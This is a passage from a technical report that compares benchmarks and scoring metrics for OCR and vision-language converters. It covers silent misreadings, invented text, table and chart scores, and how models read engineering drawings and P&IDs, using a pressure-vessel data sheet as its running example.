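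Milder changes produced the kind of silent error that matters more in practice. The researchers replaced key words in normal sentences with absurd ones of a similar shape. DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "Squeaker" as "Square" and "rebound" as "rebroadcast". These replacements lowered the score by 11.2 points in Tiny mode but only 0.6 in Base mode. This fits the formula above, since a converter working from a less detailed image has less evidence to correct its predictions.

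The experiment doesn't quite support Liang and colleagues' conclusion that most of the model's accuracy in its compressed modes came from "linguistic hallucination". Failing on random letters proves that the converter needs context to read them, but not that it was guessing when it read ordinary words correctly. The failures on random text also weren't very deceptive. "EYuoV" became "E'vuol", which is as obviously broken as the output of old OCR.

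A whole page of nonsense is also an extreme case. In FaithC4, where only 4.1% of English words consisted of random letters, the newer DeepSeek-OCR 2 misread 3.83% of those words. A typical data sheet falls between the two tests because it has ordinary headings and notes, but also long runs of tags and values that give a converter little context. Higher resolution is justified for such a page.

### Filling a gap and overriding clear print

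If a coffee stain covers the second digit of the vessel's design pressure and the converter writes 1.3, it has filled a gap. If the digit is a clear 8 and the converter still writes 1.3 because that value is more common, it has overridden the evidence. Lee and colleagues use this distinction to separate their own test from earlier work on damaged text. A better scan, or permission to leave a blank, may help with a gap but doesn't help much with an override, and an operator who sees a clean scan has no reason to suspect an override.

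The earlier work, *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, June 2025), introduced a benchmark called KIE-HVQA. Its 400 test items are questions about details in identity cards, receipts, invoices and similar documents in which the researchers had blurred or covered some of the characters. Under their rule, a converter should copy clear characters, include damaged characters that a person could still recognise but mark them as uncertain, and put a space where nobody could tell what the character was. In their example, the word "Beautiful" has a partly covered "e" and a hidden "ti", so a faithful output keeps the "e" and leaves out the "ti".

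On the unclear characters, GPT-4o scored 36.13 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.64. GPT-4o scored even lower, 22.78, on the clear characters, so the task was hard partly for reasons other than missing evidence, and these scores should not be read as invention rates. A 7-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues trained on the rule averaged 58.05 across the benchmark, against 30.21 for GPT-4o. Converters can therefore learn to respect gaps better, though a score of 58 still leaves much to improve. All the commercial models in this test are now old.

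*When Low CER is Not Enough* has examples of both gap-filling and overriding from real archives. The July 2026 study uses 175 page images from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985, mostly typewritten reports that were microfilmed and later scanned in pure black and white. Where the researchers could write their own prompt, they told the model not to correct or invent anything and to mark unreadable text as "[ilegible]".

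On a patch with no recoverable text, most of the VLMs shown wrote plausible words anyway. Different models wrote different words, which is good evidence that the words didn't come from the image. Elsewhere, the models changed legible print. They replaced one person's name with another's, swapped countries and added people to lists of names. In an archive used for human-rights investigations, an extra name on a list is a serious error. Qwen 3.6 also corrected spelling inconsistently, fixing "avejas" but keeping "permamentes".

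The study shows that these failures happen but doesn't count them. The VLMs did make fewer character errors. The median character error rate (WER computed on characters instead of words) was 1.72% for Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode, against 5.74% for docTR and 11.86% for Tesseract. An archivist who went back to traditional OCR to avoid invented names would get many more misread characters, and an averaged score isn't enough to decide whether that is a good trade.

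### Evidence that good converters copy well

The strongest case for trusting a converter comes from the DAISY Consortium's comparison. The Consortium compared about 70,000 words of running text from each conversion of a 317-page Canadian public-inquiry report and checked the apparent errors against the printed page. The two million words in the title seem to count the same text repeatedly, since about 28 runs of the AI tools at 70,000 words each add up to roughly that number.

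With an ordinary prompt, Gemini Flash 3.5 made four real changes. It corrected two grammar or typing errors, altered the spelling of a Mi'kmaq place name and changed the surname Mae to Mac. The testers then added an instruction to transcribe "character for character" and leave mistakes alone. Over five more runs, the model made between zero and two changes per run, or at worst one changed word in 35,000.

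DAISY Consortium concludes that with the stronger prompt, the model preserved meaning and altered no names or places. This is slightly overstated, because two of the remaining changes altered the spelling of Mi'kmaq proper nouns, and a search for the correct spelling would miss those names. Still, the result agrees with FaithC4, in which Gemini-3-Flash restored no scrambled words. A converter can evidently use a language model without rewriting the text.

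Other tools did worse on the same report. Marker, a document parser, made the same seven changes in all seven runs, including "denturist" to "dentist". Mistral's OCR service turned the place name Portapique into "Portuguese" in all five runs. Equalify Reflow, which has a language model edit each page, changed Highway 4 to Highway 2 in one run and replaced words with synonyms in others. PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 made eight to twelve errors per run and sometimes dropped digits, turning 11:30 into ":30". ABBYY FineReader made seven errors when set to English and one after the testers added French.

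Some of these errors recur on every run, so converting the page again and comparing the outputs would not expose them, though it might expose the Highway 2 error.

The text embedded in a PDF can also differ from what is on the page. The testers had planned to use the report's embedded text as the correct version, but it differed from Gemini's first conversion in 3.34% of words, mostly because of errors in the embedded text, such as "COvID" for "COVID" and words run together.

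The test covered one document with clean page images, and the testers left out tables and any paragraph shorter than 100 characters. This made the comparison cleaner, but a pressure-vessel data sheet consists almost entirely of tables and short text. One wrong word in 35,000 is an impressive rate for prose, but an engineer can infer very little from it about whether the cell containing 1.8 was converted correctly.

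The value of the stronger prompt also varies. When Lee and colleagues told two small Qwen models not to correct anything, the damage from altered text fell by roughly 30% to 50%, but both models made slightly more errors on clean pages. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on those pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66% of words. In the Uruguayan study, similar instructions didn't stop models from inventing text. The prompt is easy to add and worth including, but it doesn't replace checking the output.

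### The same fault in speech transcripts

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper in April and May 2023. About 1.4% of the transcriptions contained invented text, and 38% of those transcriptions included something harmful, such as imaginary violence or a false medical condition. In December 2023, Whisper still invented text for 12 of the 187 recordings where it had done so before. Services from five other companies invented no text for these recordings, though the researchers had selected them because Whisper failed on them.

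Later work found the fault in other models. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) found invented text from all seven models they tested, including Nvidia's. The rates, 21% to 44%, come from deliberately difficult clips and don't apply to normal use. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) reports that whisper-large-v3 still wrote words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips, and that further training cut this to 2.4%.

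The invented sentences are fluent, so a reader needs the recording to identify them. If a clinic deletes its audio after transcription, to protect privacy or save space, nobody can check the transcript, just as nobody can check a Xerox scan after the customer has shredded the original.

### A test that would settle it

FaithC4 altered words on clean pages and tested GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, which are lighter models in their makers' ranges, along with open models, most of them small. The DAISY test used prose, and KIE-HVQA used models from 2024 and 2025. Finding out whether current converters copy engineering values faithfully would require testing the leading models and parsers on those values.

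Matched pages would show whether a converter is overriding the print with expected values or just misreading it. The tester prints the same data sheet twice, with a common value in a given cell of one version and an unusual but possible value in the same cell of the other. The test would need to cover digits, decimal points, units and tags, in both tables and notes. If the converter misreads the unusual values more often, and its errors lean towards the common ones, expectation is overriding the print. If it misreads both versions equally often, the problem is ordinary misreading.

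The tester would then repeat the pages as good scans, poor scans and scans with some characters completely hidden, and have people decide which characters are still legible. Every converter would get the same instruction to copy literally and mark what it can't read. For hidden characters, the tester would record how often each converter writes a value anyway. All rates should be shares of all the values tested, to avoid the confusion over the 58.63%. Running each page several times would show which errors repeat.

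Showing that a converter rarely misreads values takes a large sample. If a converter gets each value wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no errors in n values is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this drops below 5% once n reaches about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that a converter misreads fewer than one legible value in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 values without an error, or 750 data sheets with 40 values each. The true requirement is higher because values on the same page share a font and a scan, so their errors are not independent. Even at one error in 10,000, about one such sheet in 250 would contain a wrong value.

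## Do accuracy scores show the errors that matter?

A buyer choosing a converter usually has only benchmark scores to compare. Most of these are averages over a page or over thousands of pages, and they give the 8 in 1.8 MPa no more weight than any other character. On a data sheet with 3,500 characters, misreading one digit produces the same character error rate (CER) as dropping one comma, 1/3,500 or about 0.03%.

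Even a very accurate converter will make a mistake if it reads enough values. If it reads each value correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 values (25 data sheets with 40 values each) is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If errors cluster on bad scans, more sheets will be error-free, but an average of one value per thousand will still be wrong.

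### Table similarity and pass/fail tests

Tables have their own measures. A common one, TEDS (tree-edit-distance-based similarity), represents a table as a tree, with a branch for each row and a leaf for each cell. It counts the edits needed to turn the converter's tree into the correct one, and divides by the size of the larger tree:

TEDS = 1 − edits / nodes.

A cell with the wrong text counts as a fraction of an edit, depending on how much of the text differs. Suppose the vessel's table has 20 rows of two cells, a label and a value, which makes 61 nodes including the rows and the table itself. Reading 1.8 as 1.3 changes one of three characters and counts as a third of an edit, so the table still scores 99.5%.

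Other similarity measures dilute errors in the same way, and some penalise harmless differences heavily. *ParseBench-2* describes a table measure on which a 459-cell table with ten wrong numbers scored 98.7 out of 100. On the same measure, a table with its rows and columns swapped scored 13.2, lower than a table with half its rows missing. In another example, a page scored 63.8 on a text measure when a sidebar had moved and 81.9 when the sidebar was missing.

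Pass/fail benchmarks avoid some of this by using specific checks, such as whether the cell beside "Design pressure" contains 1.8. The score is the share of checks that the output passes. One such benchmark, olmOCR-bench, has 7,010 checks on 1,403 pages. A wrong digit fails a check if someone wrote a check for that cell, but the pass rate gives that failure the same weight as a trivial one.

The checks can also be incomplete, wrong or too strict. In the first version of LlamaIndex's ParseBench, the chart checks covered only 13% of the plotted values, and some used a neighbouring bar's value as the correct answer. The formatting checks accepted only one of the two standard ways to mark bold text in Markdown, so a page that used the other could lose up to 67 points.

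### Penalties based on consequences

LlamaIndex took a different approach in *ParseBench-2* (November 2026). Its researchers first decided how much each kind of error should cost, then adjusted the scoring formulas until they behaved that way. They sorted changes into four levels:

| Level | Meaning | Examples in tables | Required drop (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Can mislead a reader | A wrong digit, two swapped column headers | At least 10 |
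| Major | Leaves a visible gap | A missing value, a dropped unit | At least 5 |
| Minor | Preserves the meaning | A reworded header, a dropped trailing zero | 1 to 25 |
| Benign | Same information in another form | Bold row labels, a dash in an empty cell | None |

The levels cover 216 types of error and 90 benign variations. The researchers left another 24 types ungraded because their seriousness depends on the application.

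To test a scoring formula, the researchers take a page with a correct transcription, make one change and see how far the score falls. Changing an amount on a form from $4,200 to $4,700 must lower the score by at least ten points, while moving the same field into a two-column table must not lower it at all. Repeating such changes across many pages produced 16,059 scenarios. Coding agents then proposed revisions to the formulas, and people reviewed them. One formula deducted too few points when a stray decimal point turned 35 into 3.5. After it was revised, the share of test tables that lost the required ten points rose from 56% to 98%.

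The final score for a page is

S = min(m, c),

where m measures how much of the content the converter recovered and c is a cap that falls with each serious error. A converter therefore can't make up for a wrong number by getting the rest of a long page right. Apart from an adjustment for long pages, the cap is

c = 1 − 0.10C − 0.05M − 0.01N,

where C, M and N are the numbers of critical, major and minor errors. The minor errors together can't take off more than 0.15, and the cap can't fall below zero. On long pages, the first error at each level counts in full and later ones count for less. Five wrong numbers on a 300-token page of text bring the cap down to 50 out of 100, but on a 1,200-token page they bring it down only to 76.7.

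If the converter gets only the design pressure wrong in the vessel's table, 19 of the 20 values are right, so m is 95%. The cap is 90%, so the table scores 90, compared with 99.5 under TEDS.

One rule could work badly for data sheets. Three or more errors of the same level in one column count as a single column error. This makes sense when a whole column has shifted, but a data sheet may have all its values in one column. By the paper's description, two wrong values there would lower the cap to 80, and a third could raise it back to 90.

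The cap makes a large difference when a converter invents content. On one page of text, Mistral OCR 4.1 added a table of percentages that wasn't in the document. The text metric in the first ParseBench gave this output 98.6, the same score it gave an output without the invented table. The new metric gave the output with the table 58.7 and the one without it 100.

### A ranking by one of the contestants

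*ParseBench-2* has 4,317 pages and scores six abilities: text, formatting, tables, charts, forms and visual grounding, which means locating each piece of output on the page. LlamaIndex's researchers tested 44 configurations of parsers and models. These six came first:

| System (November 2026) | Overall | Text | Tables | Charts | Forms | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | 90.1 | 90.3 | 94.6 | 92.6 | 81.8 | $0.028 |
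| LlamaParse (Agentic) | 86.0 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 77.4 | 80.9 | $0.013 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 74.1 | 77.8 | $0.065 |
| LlamaParse (Cost Effective) | 84.6 | 85.5 | 87.2 | 73.1 | 81.2 | $0.004 |
| Gemini 4 argon (low) | 84.2 | 89.7 | 92.8 | 68.2 | 77.2 | $0.027 |
| Reducto | 83.9 | 81.9 | 84.9 | 89.1 | 80.9 | $0.030 |

LlamaIndex makes LlamaParse, which takes three of the top four places. The researchers reviewed every parser's lowest-scoring pages for mistakes in the answer key or the scoring, in at least three rounds, but they also chose the test pages, the penalties and the weights.

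The evidence that the new metrics are better is partly circular. According to the paper, the formatting metric penalised 96% of critical errors heavily enough, compared with 5% for its predecessor. But the researchers acknowledge that they tuned the new metrics on the same scenarios, and the older ones weren't designed to follow this policy, so the comparison mainly shows that the tuning worked. Single examples such as the invented percentage table are more convincing, because almost anyone would agree that a made-up table makes an output worse.

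Charts account for about 3.1 of the 4.4 points by which the best LlamaParse configuration leads Claude Opus 5.5. The gap is half a point on tables, and Claude is ahead on text. For a company that converts data sheets without charts, the better reason to choose LlamaParse may be its price per page, which is less than half of Claude's.

Chart scores ranged from 1.2 to 92.6 across the systems. Several products describe charts in words by default instead of extracting the data, so a very low score may reflect a setting the customer can change.

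These figures are still averages. A table score of 94.6 could mean that 54% of pages had one critical error each, or that about 5% failed completely, with the remaining pages perfect in either case. An engineer would notice a complete failure but might miss one wrong digit. The paper also reports how many errors each system made at each level, and those counts are more useful here than the ranking.

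Some evaluators ask a language model which of two outputs is better, so they don't have to write scoring rules. LlamaIndex's researchers tried this with Claude Haiku 5.5 and a prompt published by Reducto, a rival parser company. They gave the model the page and two outputs, and let it declare a tie. It usually chose a correct output over one with an error. When both had errors, it chose the one with the worse error in 29% of comparisons. When the outputs differed only in harmless ways, it often chose one instead of declaring a tie.

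This test was limited to one page per error type, one judgment per comparison and the smallest of Anthropic's current models. "Worse" here means worse under LlamaIndex's own policy. A larger model with a more detailed prompt might do better, but a buyer should be wary of rankings that depend on a model's overall preference.

### Serious errors that barely affect a score

PureDocBench, the benchmark in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, has 1,475 pages that its researchers generated from web code, so they know exactly what each page contains. In one parsing error, a pressure was off by a factor of a million, the difference between a pascal and a megapascal. In another, an extra zero turned an authentication timeout of 30,000 milliseconds into 300,000, while the text around it stayed correct. Both errors occurred on clean images.

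Some of the errors could be detected from the output alone. GLM-OCR changed the total on a bill of lading from $426,370 to $420,370 but copied the amount in words correctly, so comparing the two would have exposed the mistake. There was no such clue when FD-RL, a specialised model, read the thickness notation "δ3-δ50" as "53-550", or when Gemini 3.1 Pro changed revenue growth of 11% to 112%. Gemini made that error on an image with simulated uneven lighting, although it read the figure correctly on both the clean page and a more heavily degraded version.

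The benchmark's overall score averages text similarity, formula accuracy and TEDS, so it dilutes errors like the extra zero in the timeout, which is a single added character. Among models released up to September 2026, GLM-5.3-Flash had the best average, 79.69, and the mean for all 58 models was 63.84. Those scores show that parsing is far from solved, but not how many of the lost points came from wrong numbers. The researchers write that the metrics need refinement, and they present the wrong values as examples without counting how often such errors occur.

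Scores also depend on the condition of the pages. PureDocBench includes a clean image of each page, a version with simulated damage, and a "real" version, such as a phone photograph of a printout or a compressed screenshot. Compared with the clean images, scores fell by an average of 3.34 points with simulated damage and 11.61 points on the real versions. TeleOCR came first on clean pages with 87.16 but dropped to 69.08 on the real ones, where Gemini 3.6 Flash led with 75.73. A company with an archive of old photocopies could easily choose the wrong converter if it relied on the clean-page ranking.

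Unreadable images account for part of that drop. Human reviewers judged 83 of the 1,475 real images unreadable. When the researchers excluded those images for 51 of the models, scores on the remaining real images rose by an average of 2.32 points, though the ranking hardly changed.

A score can also miss misassociation entirely. For plain text recognition, *CC-OCR V2* counts how many of the correct words or characters appear anywhere in the output, so a model isn't penalised for reading columns in a different order. But if a converter swapped the vessel's design pressure (1.8 MPa) and test pressure (2.34 MPa), every character would still be present and the page would get full marks.

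The paper shows models putting correctly read values under the wrong headers, which it calls "schema-axis inversion", and losing track of which rows a merged cell covers. It doesn't report how often either error occurs.

In the August 2026 revision of the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93.99 for recognition but 69.38 for extracting named fields and 66.51 for parsing. These tasks use different documents and metrics, so the gap doesn't measure misassociation, but a buyer who saw only the recognition score would be far too confident. The paper also has a conflict of interest, because several of its authors work on Alibaba's Qwen team and Qwen3.7-Plus ranks first overall with 76.57.

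### Charts have no printed answer

A converter can copy the value of a bar if the chart prints it above the bar. Otherwise it has to estimate the value from the axis. A person using digitising software marks two points on the axis with known values, v₁ and v₂, at heights y₁ and y₂. The software then works out the value at any other height y:

v = v₁ + (y − y₁)(v₂ − v₁)/(y₂ − y₁).

Suppose a bar chart's vertical axis runs from 0 to 100 over 300 pixels. A bar 210 pixels tall has a value of 70, and misjudging its top by three pixels changes the value by only 1. But misreading the axis label 100 as 1,000 multiplies every value by ten, and the table still looks normal because the values stay in proportion.

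Early chart converters combined geometry of this kind with OCR and often failed on unfamiliar chart styles. DePlot, introduced in 2023, was an early model that converted the picture directly into a table, which a language model could then use to answer questions. The DePlot paper also introduced relative mapping similarity (RMS), now the most widely used score for this task. RMS gives each value a key that combines its series name and its horizontal-axis label. If the key doesn't match, the value counts as missing even if the number is right.

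In *EpiCurveBench*, Berkane and Majumder (2026) argue that RMS scoring is too harsh. They tested models on 1,000 real charts of disease outbreaks, with a median of 156 data points per chart. On one chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted every value correctly but used different column headers, and it scored 4.2% on RMS. On another, GPT-5.2 extracted the right values but dated them one day off, and it scored 46.5%.

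Their own score, EpiCurveSimilarity (ECS), lines up the two series in order and allows for gaps. A missing or extra point costs one unit. A value within 1% of the axis range costs a small fraction of a unit, and a value further off costs a whole one. The score is then

ECS = 1 − total cost / (matched points + gaps).

Which model ranked first depended on the metric. In May 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on ECS with 52.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 43.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 with 42.0% and Qwen3-VL with 27.5%. Claude ranked first on RMS, where all four scored between 18.0% and 22.8%. Two specialised chart models did much worse than the general ones on ECS, scoring 9.4% and 11.4%.

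Newer models have replaced all four, so these scores probably understate what is possible now. A perfect score isn't a realistic target, because two people who digitised the same charts agreed at 90.9% on average, and at 81.7% for series with more than 100 points. The general models lost marks mainly for inaccurate values and missed points. Letting a model crop and enlarge the image with code didn't reliably help, because it often cropped the wrong region. Gemini's overall score fell to 48.0%, although its score on the 100 charts that Berkane and Majumder chose for their variety rose from 56.9% to 69.4%.

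The two 2026 benchmarks use different standards for a correct reading. For a series that runs from 0 to 100, reading 70 as 71.5 gets no credit under ECS. It gets full credit under *ParseBench-2* if the chart has no printed values, because the tolerance for such charts is 2% of the range.

ECS and LlamaIndex's policy also treat shifted data differently. The GPT-5.2 table with the one-day shift scored 95.2% on ECS, whereas LlamaIndex's policy counts values shifted by one category as a critical error. Both approaches are reasonable, since a shift of one day hardly changes the shape of an epidemic, but the same shift on a pump curve would pair each flow rate with the wrong pressure.

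Berkane and Majumder checked their score, ECS, against a practical use. A higher ECS correlated with smaller errors in the total number of cases (rank correlation −0.58) and the date of the peak (−0.51), but much more weakly with smaller errors in the height of the peak (−0.29). An engineer who needs the maximum load from a chart would therefore learn little from a model's ECS. LlamaIndex's researchers list a comparable test of their own scores as future work.

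### Matching the score to the job

A useful score has to reflect how much harm an error would do in the application. *ParseBench-2* records errors separately from their penalties, so users can set their own penalties and recalculate the scores without rerunning the converters.

The default penalties would be a poor fit for the pressure vessel. On a form, a converter loses ten points for a wrong value and five for a value it marks as illegible. Suppose it would read a smudged pressure correctly with probability q. Guessing loses 10(1 − q) points on average, so it scores better than marking the value as illegible whenever q is above one half. A developer who optimises for this score has a reason to build a converter that guesses, and its wrong guesses are silent errors.

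Let q be the probability that the converter's guess is right. If a wrong value does harm w and a blank does harm b, the converter should guess only when q is greater than 1 − b/w. If it leaves a design pressure blank, an engineer might spend a few minutes finding the value in the original scan. If a wrong value would do a hundred times as much harm, the converter should leave the blank unless its guess is at least 99% likely to be right.

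The test pages should come from the company's own archive, in their usual condition, with reference values that a person has checked. For the wall calculation, the tester needs to check only the design pressure, the diameter and the grade of steel, which determines the allowable stress. The main result would be the share of sheets on which all three are right, with the correct labels and units. Wrong values, missing values and values attached to the wrong label need separate counts, because a missing value is easier to notice than a wrong one.

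The acceptable error in a value read from a chart can also depend on the calculation that uses it. Wall thickness is proportional to design pressure, so reading the pressure 2% too low makes the wall 2% too thin. Whether that is acceptable depends on the design's safety margin, which no general benchmark can take into account.

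## How well are engineering drawings and circuit diagrams read?

The vessel's data sheet has a sketch as well as a table. Suppose the sketch shows 500 mm across the shell and 400 mm across the support ring below it. A converter could read both numbers correctly but assign the 400 mm to the shell. Because wall thickness is proportional to diameter, the wall would then be calculated as 2.61 mm instead of 3.26 mm, which is 20% too thin.

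### Why drawings are harder than prose

A converter can copy prose in order because prose is already a string of characters, but a drawing has no such order. The converter has to identify the objects on the sheet and work out how they relate, then express that in words, a table or a graph.

Much of a drawing's meaning lies in its connections. Where two wires cross in a circuit diagram, a small dot may be the only sign that they join. According to *CircuitReason-1k* (Yang, An and colleagues, 2026), a circuit's meaning also depends on polarity and on the direction in which the engineer chose to measure a current. The number of possible connections grows quickly with the number of items. A drawing with 73 items has 73 × 72 / 2 = 2,628 pairs that a line could join. If 101 of those pairs are joined, and a converter gets each one right 99% of the time, independently, its chance of getting all 101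 right is 0.99¹⁰¹, or about 36%.

Mechanical drawings also spread one object over several views. In orthographic projection, the drafter shows a part from the front, from above and from the side. A hole may appear as a circle labelled with its diameter in one view and as a pair of dashed lines labelled with its depth in another. The reader has to recognise that both show the same hole.

Symbols in engineering drawings are small and depend on convention, so a short arc on a floor plan can be a door. Position matters too, because engineers draw familiar circuits in familiar arrangements. In November 2026, *NEMESIS2.0* reported a test in which a language model had to identify the structure of seven circuits. Given only netlists, which list every connection, the model was right in 20% to 80% of runs, depending on the circuit. It was right every time when it also had the schematic.

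Finally, the sheets are large. At 200 dots per inch, a 2.5 mm digit is about 20 pixels tall. If a model's software shrinks a sheet from 6,800 pixels wide to 1,700, the digit ends up about five pixels tall, which is hardly enough to tell a 3 from an 8.

### Questions about whole sheets

*LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models answer questions about complete drawings. The October benchmark has 107 sheets and 377 questions: 174 on mechanical drawings, 75 on architectural ones and 128 on transport. Annotators with engineering backgrounds wrote the questions with help from language models and checked the answers against the drawings. Each of the 11 models received a whole sheet and one question at a time, and answered every question in three runs.

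An answer received credit only if every essential part was right. Three language models graded the answers, and a person who reviewed 90 of their decisions agreed with 95.6% of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average across the three fields, at 52.65%. It scored 58.81% on mechanical drawings, 48.89% on architectural ones and 50.26% on transport. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, averaged 24.79%. Gemini 3.5 Flash almost matched GPT-5.6 Sol on mechanical drawings with 57.47% but scored only 31.77% on transport, so a model's score on mechanical drawings is a poor guide to how well it reads transport drawings.

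The researchers also sorted a sample of the errors by the stage at which the model went wrong:

| Stage | What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Relation reconstruction | Right objects, wrong connection, order, direction or match between views | 47.3% |
| Integrated reasoning | Evidence mostly available, wrong calculation or conclusion | 23.4% |
| Object association | Plausible reading, attached to the wrong object | 17.2% |
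| Local evidence | Misread text, number, symbol or shape | 12.1% |

The smallest category of errors was misreading what is printed, so a better character recogniser would fix few of the errors, and a character error rate would not count most of them.

This test asks models questions directly, without a converter, but its results set a rough limit on what a converter built on the same models could pass on. A model that can't work out which valve a pipe leads to when asked about that pipe is unlikely to record the connection correctly while describing the whole sheet. The limit is rough because a converter doesn't have to do the final reasoning. If the shares in the table also held for GPT-5.6 Sol's own errors, about 36% of all the questions would have failed before the reasoning stage, and a perfect downstream model could have answered at most 64% from the same reading of the sheet.

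Closer views of the sheet raise scores substantially. In a separate comparison, four models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash) averaged 36.38% when given only the whole sheet. Adding four fixed, overlapping crops to the same request raised the average to 49.34%. Having the models search for relevant regions and reread them gave 49.74%, but normally took three requests per question instead of one. These are four-model averages, so they can't be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 52.65%.

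A simpler version, in which the model picked at most two likely regions and reread them, scored only 41.43%. On mechanical drawings it scored 36.47%, lower than the 44.12% the model scored with the whole sheet alone, perhaps because the model sometimes picked the wrong region.

For a converter, the fixed crops are the more useful result, because they don't depend on knowing the question.

### Newer models do much better on clean prints

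In November, *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and two models that LED-BENCH had not tested, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on drawings from real infrastructure projects. On 1,800 questions about single sheets, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.2%, GPT-6.1 Sol 91.5% and GPT-6 Astra 93.3%. The error rate fell from 27.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.7% with GPT-6 Astra.

The questions test for misassociation. Each has six options, one to four of them right. Each wrong option ties something on the sheet to the wrong object, view or reference level. A model must pick exactly the right set, which a random guess has a 1 in 56 chance of doing. GPT-6 Astra's lowest score was 87.0%, on questions about scope, such as what a printed count covers.

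It also did well on whole drawing sets. Given about 30 pages and a tool to open and enlarge them, it answered 94.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 96.1% of the same questions when it was given the relevant pages directly. Accuracy fell more for GPT-5.6 Sol and the open models when they had to find the pages themselves.

LED-BENCH's 52.65% is therefore probably well below what the best models could score now. The gap is hard to estimate because the tests differ. CivilCADBench uses clean plots, not the scanned or marked-up prints that a plant's archive is likely to contain. Its answer options also let a model check a proposed reading, while a converter has to produce one. It included no Claude or Gemini model.

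Models also had difficulty counting symbols in the same month. In *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings*, Li, Yang and Xu (2026) tested a range of models, but not GPT-6, on 1,574 counting questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest at 59.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 54.1%. On one set of floor plans, no model got more than 30% right. The researchers also point out that a model may miss one door, count an unrelated symbol and still give the right total.

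### Finding parts and understanding them

In *Enginuity*, Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues (2026) gave four models 494 diagrams from US military repair manuals, in which numbered callouts point to the parts of an assembly. The models found between 61% (GPT-5.2 Chat) and 87% (Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-VL-32B) of the numbered parts. Their descriptions of the parts scored only 0.03 to 0.18 out of 1 for overlap with the manuals' wording.

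Much of that gap comes from the test rather than from a failure to understand the parts. The manuals' descriptions are in separate parts tables, which the models did not receive for this task. A model that wrote "self-locking nut" got little credit if the table had "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE". On a measure of similarity in meaning, scores rose to between 0.14 and 0.36.

The prompt also asked for a part number for every component. With the parts table missing, a faithful converter would often have had to leave that field blank, so the prompt was likely to elicit made-up numbers. The omissions are more worrying because a parts list that ends early can look complete. Some models listed only the first 10 to 15 parts of a diagram with more than 30.

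Given both the diagram and its parts tables, the models still averaged only 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5 on 60 questions from a domain expert.

Models read the text on mechanical drawings more accurately than they interpret the geometry. In *MechVQA*, Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 general models on real part and assembly drawings in May 2026. Gemini 3 Pro Preview correctly answered 97.73% of questions about text and tables, 58% of those about projection between views and 46% of those about how parts fit together. GPT-5 scored 93.18% on text and tables and 60% on each of the other two categories.

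Special training helped MechVL, a small model with about 4 billion parameters, outscore the general models. It scored 84.85% overall, against 77.28% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best closed model. Its score on assembly rose to 84%, but projection remained its weakest subject at 64%. Unlike the general models, MechVL had been trained on other questions from the same benchmark. The answer key is also imperfect, because for many questions the researchers took the majority answer of several strong models as correct.

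### From a plant drawing to a graph

A piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID) is mostly connections, which makes it a hard test for an image-to-text converter. In work presented in June 2026, Zhu and colleagues tried to turn two P&IDs into graphs with Gemini 3 Pro, using equipment and instrument tags as nodes and the pipes and signals between them as edges. One drawing shows a nitrogen plant and has 38 nodes and 53 edges. The other shows a plant that removes sulphur from flue gas (apparently labelled a "slime and off-gas plant" in the results) and has 73 nodes and 101 edges.

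They compared two methods. In the single-step method, the model received the drawing in eight slices and wrote out the whole graph. In the two-step method, it first listed only the tags. A separate instance of the model then worked out the connections from that list, without seeing the drawing. In the best version, this second instance also had a short description of the process and a document of general design rules, such as how engineers name valves and arrange control loops. The figures are averages over ten runs:

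| Method (Gemini 3 Pro, June 2026) | Nitrogen: nodes | Nitrogen: edges | Sulphur removal: nodes | Sulphur removal: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 86.3% | 55.6% | 78.4% | 58.9% |
| Single step with process description | 87.4% | 60.0% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Two steps without design rules | 100% | 50.2% | 100% | 37.8% |
| Two steps with description and rules | 100% | 80.6% | 99.7% | 74.1% |

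Splitting the task clearly helped with the nodes. A model that only had to list tags found nearly all of them. Splitting alone made the edge results worse, as one would expect when the second instance can't see any lines. They improved when that instance was given the design rules. Zhu and colleagues never gave those rules to the single-step method, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model with both the rules and the drawing would do better still.

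The two-step method infers connections from tag names and normal practice, so its graph shows how such a plant is usually piped, which may differ from the drawing. If the drawing shows an unusual bypass, or a pipe that leads to the wrong vessel, the second instance cannot detect it. A converter that corrects a misprint causes the same problem. Even in the best version, about 10 of the 53 edges and 26 of the 101 were missing or wrong.

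Larger diagrams also caused problems in a September 2026 study of flowcharts. In *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-122B-A10B convert 240 flowcharts to text and then answer questions from that text. The model was less accurate than when it had the data behind each chart, by 38.8 percentage points for charts with up to ten nodes and 85.2 for those with 21 to 40. Part of this gap can't be blamed on the conversion, because the source data included relation labels that weren't printed in the image. But on questions about which nodes lead into a given node, accuracy was still 25.3% from the converted text, against 86.0% from the source data.

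### From a schematic to a netlist

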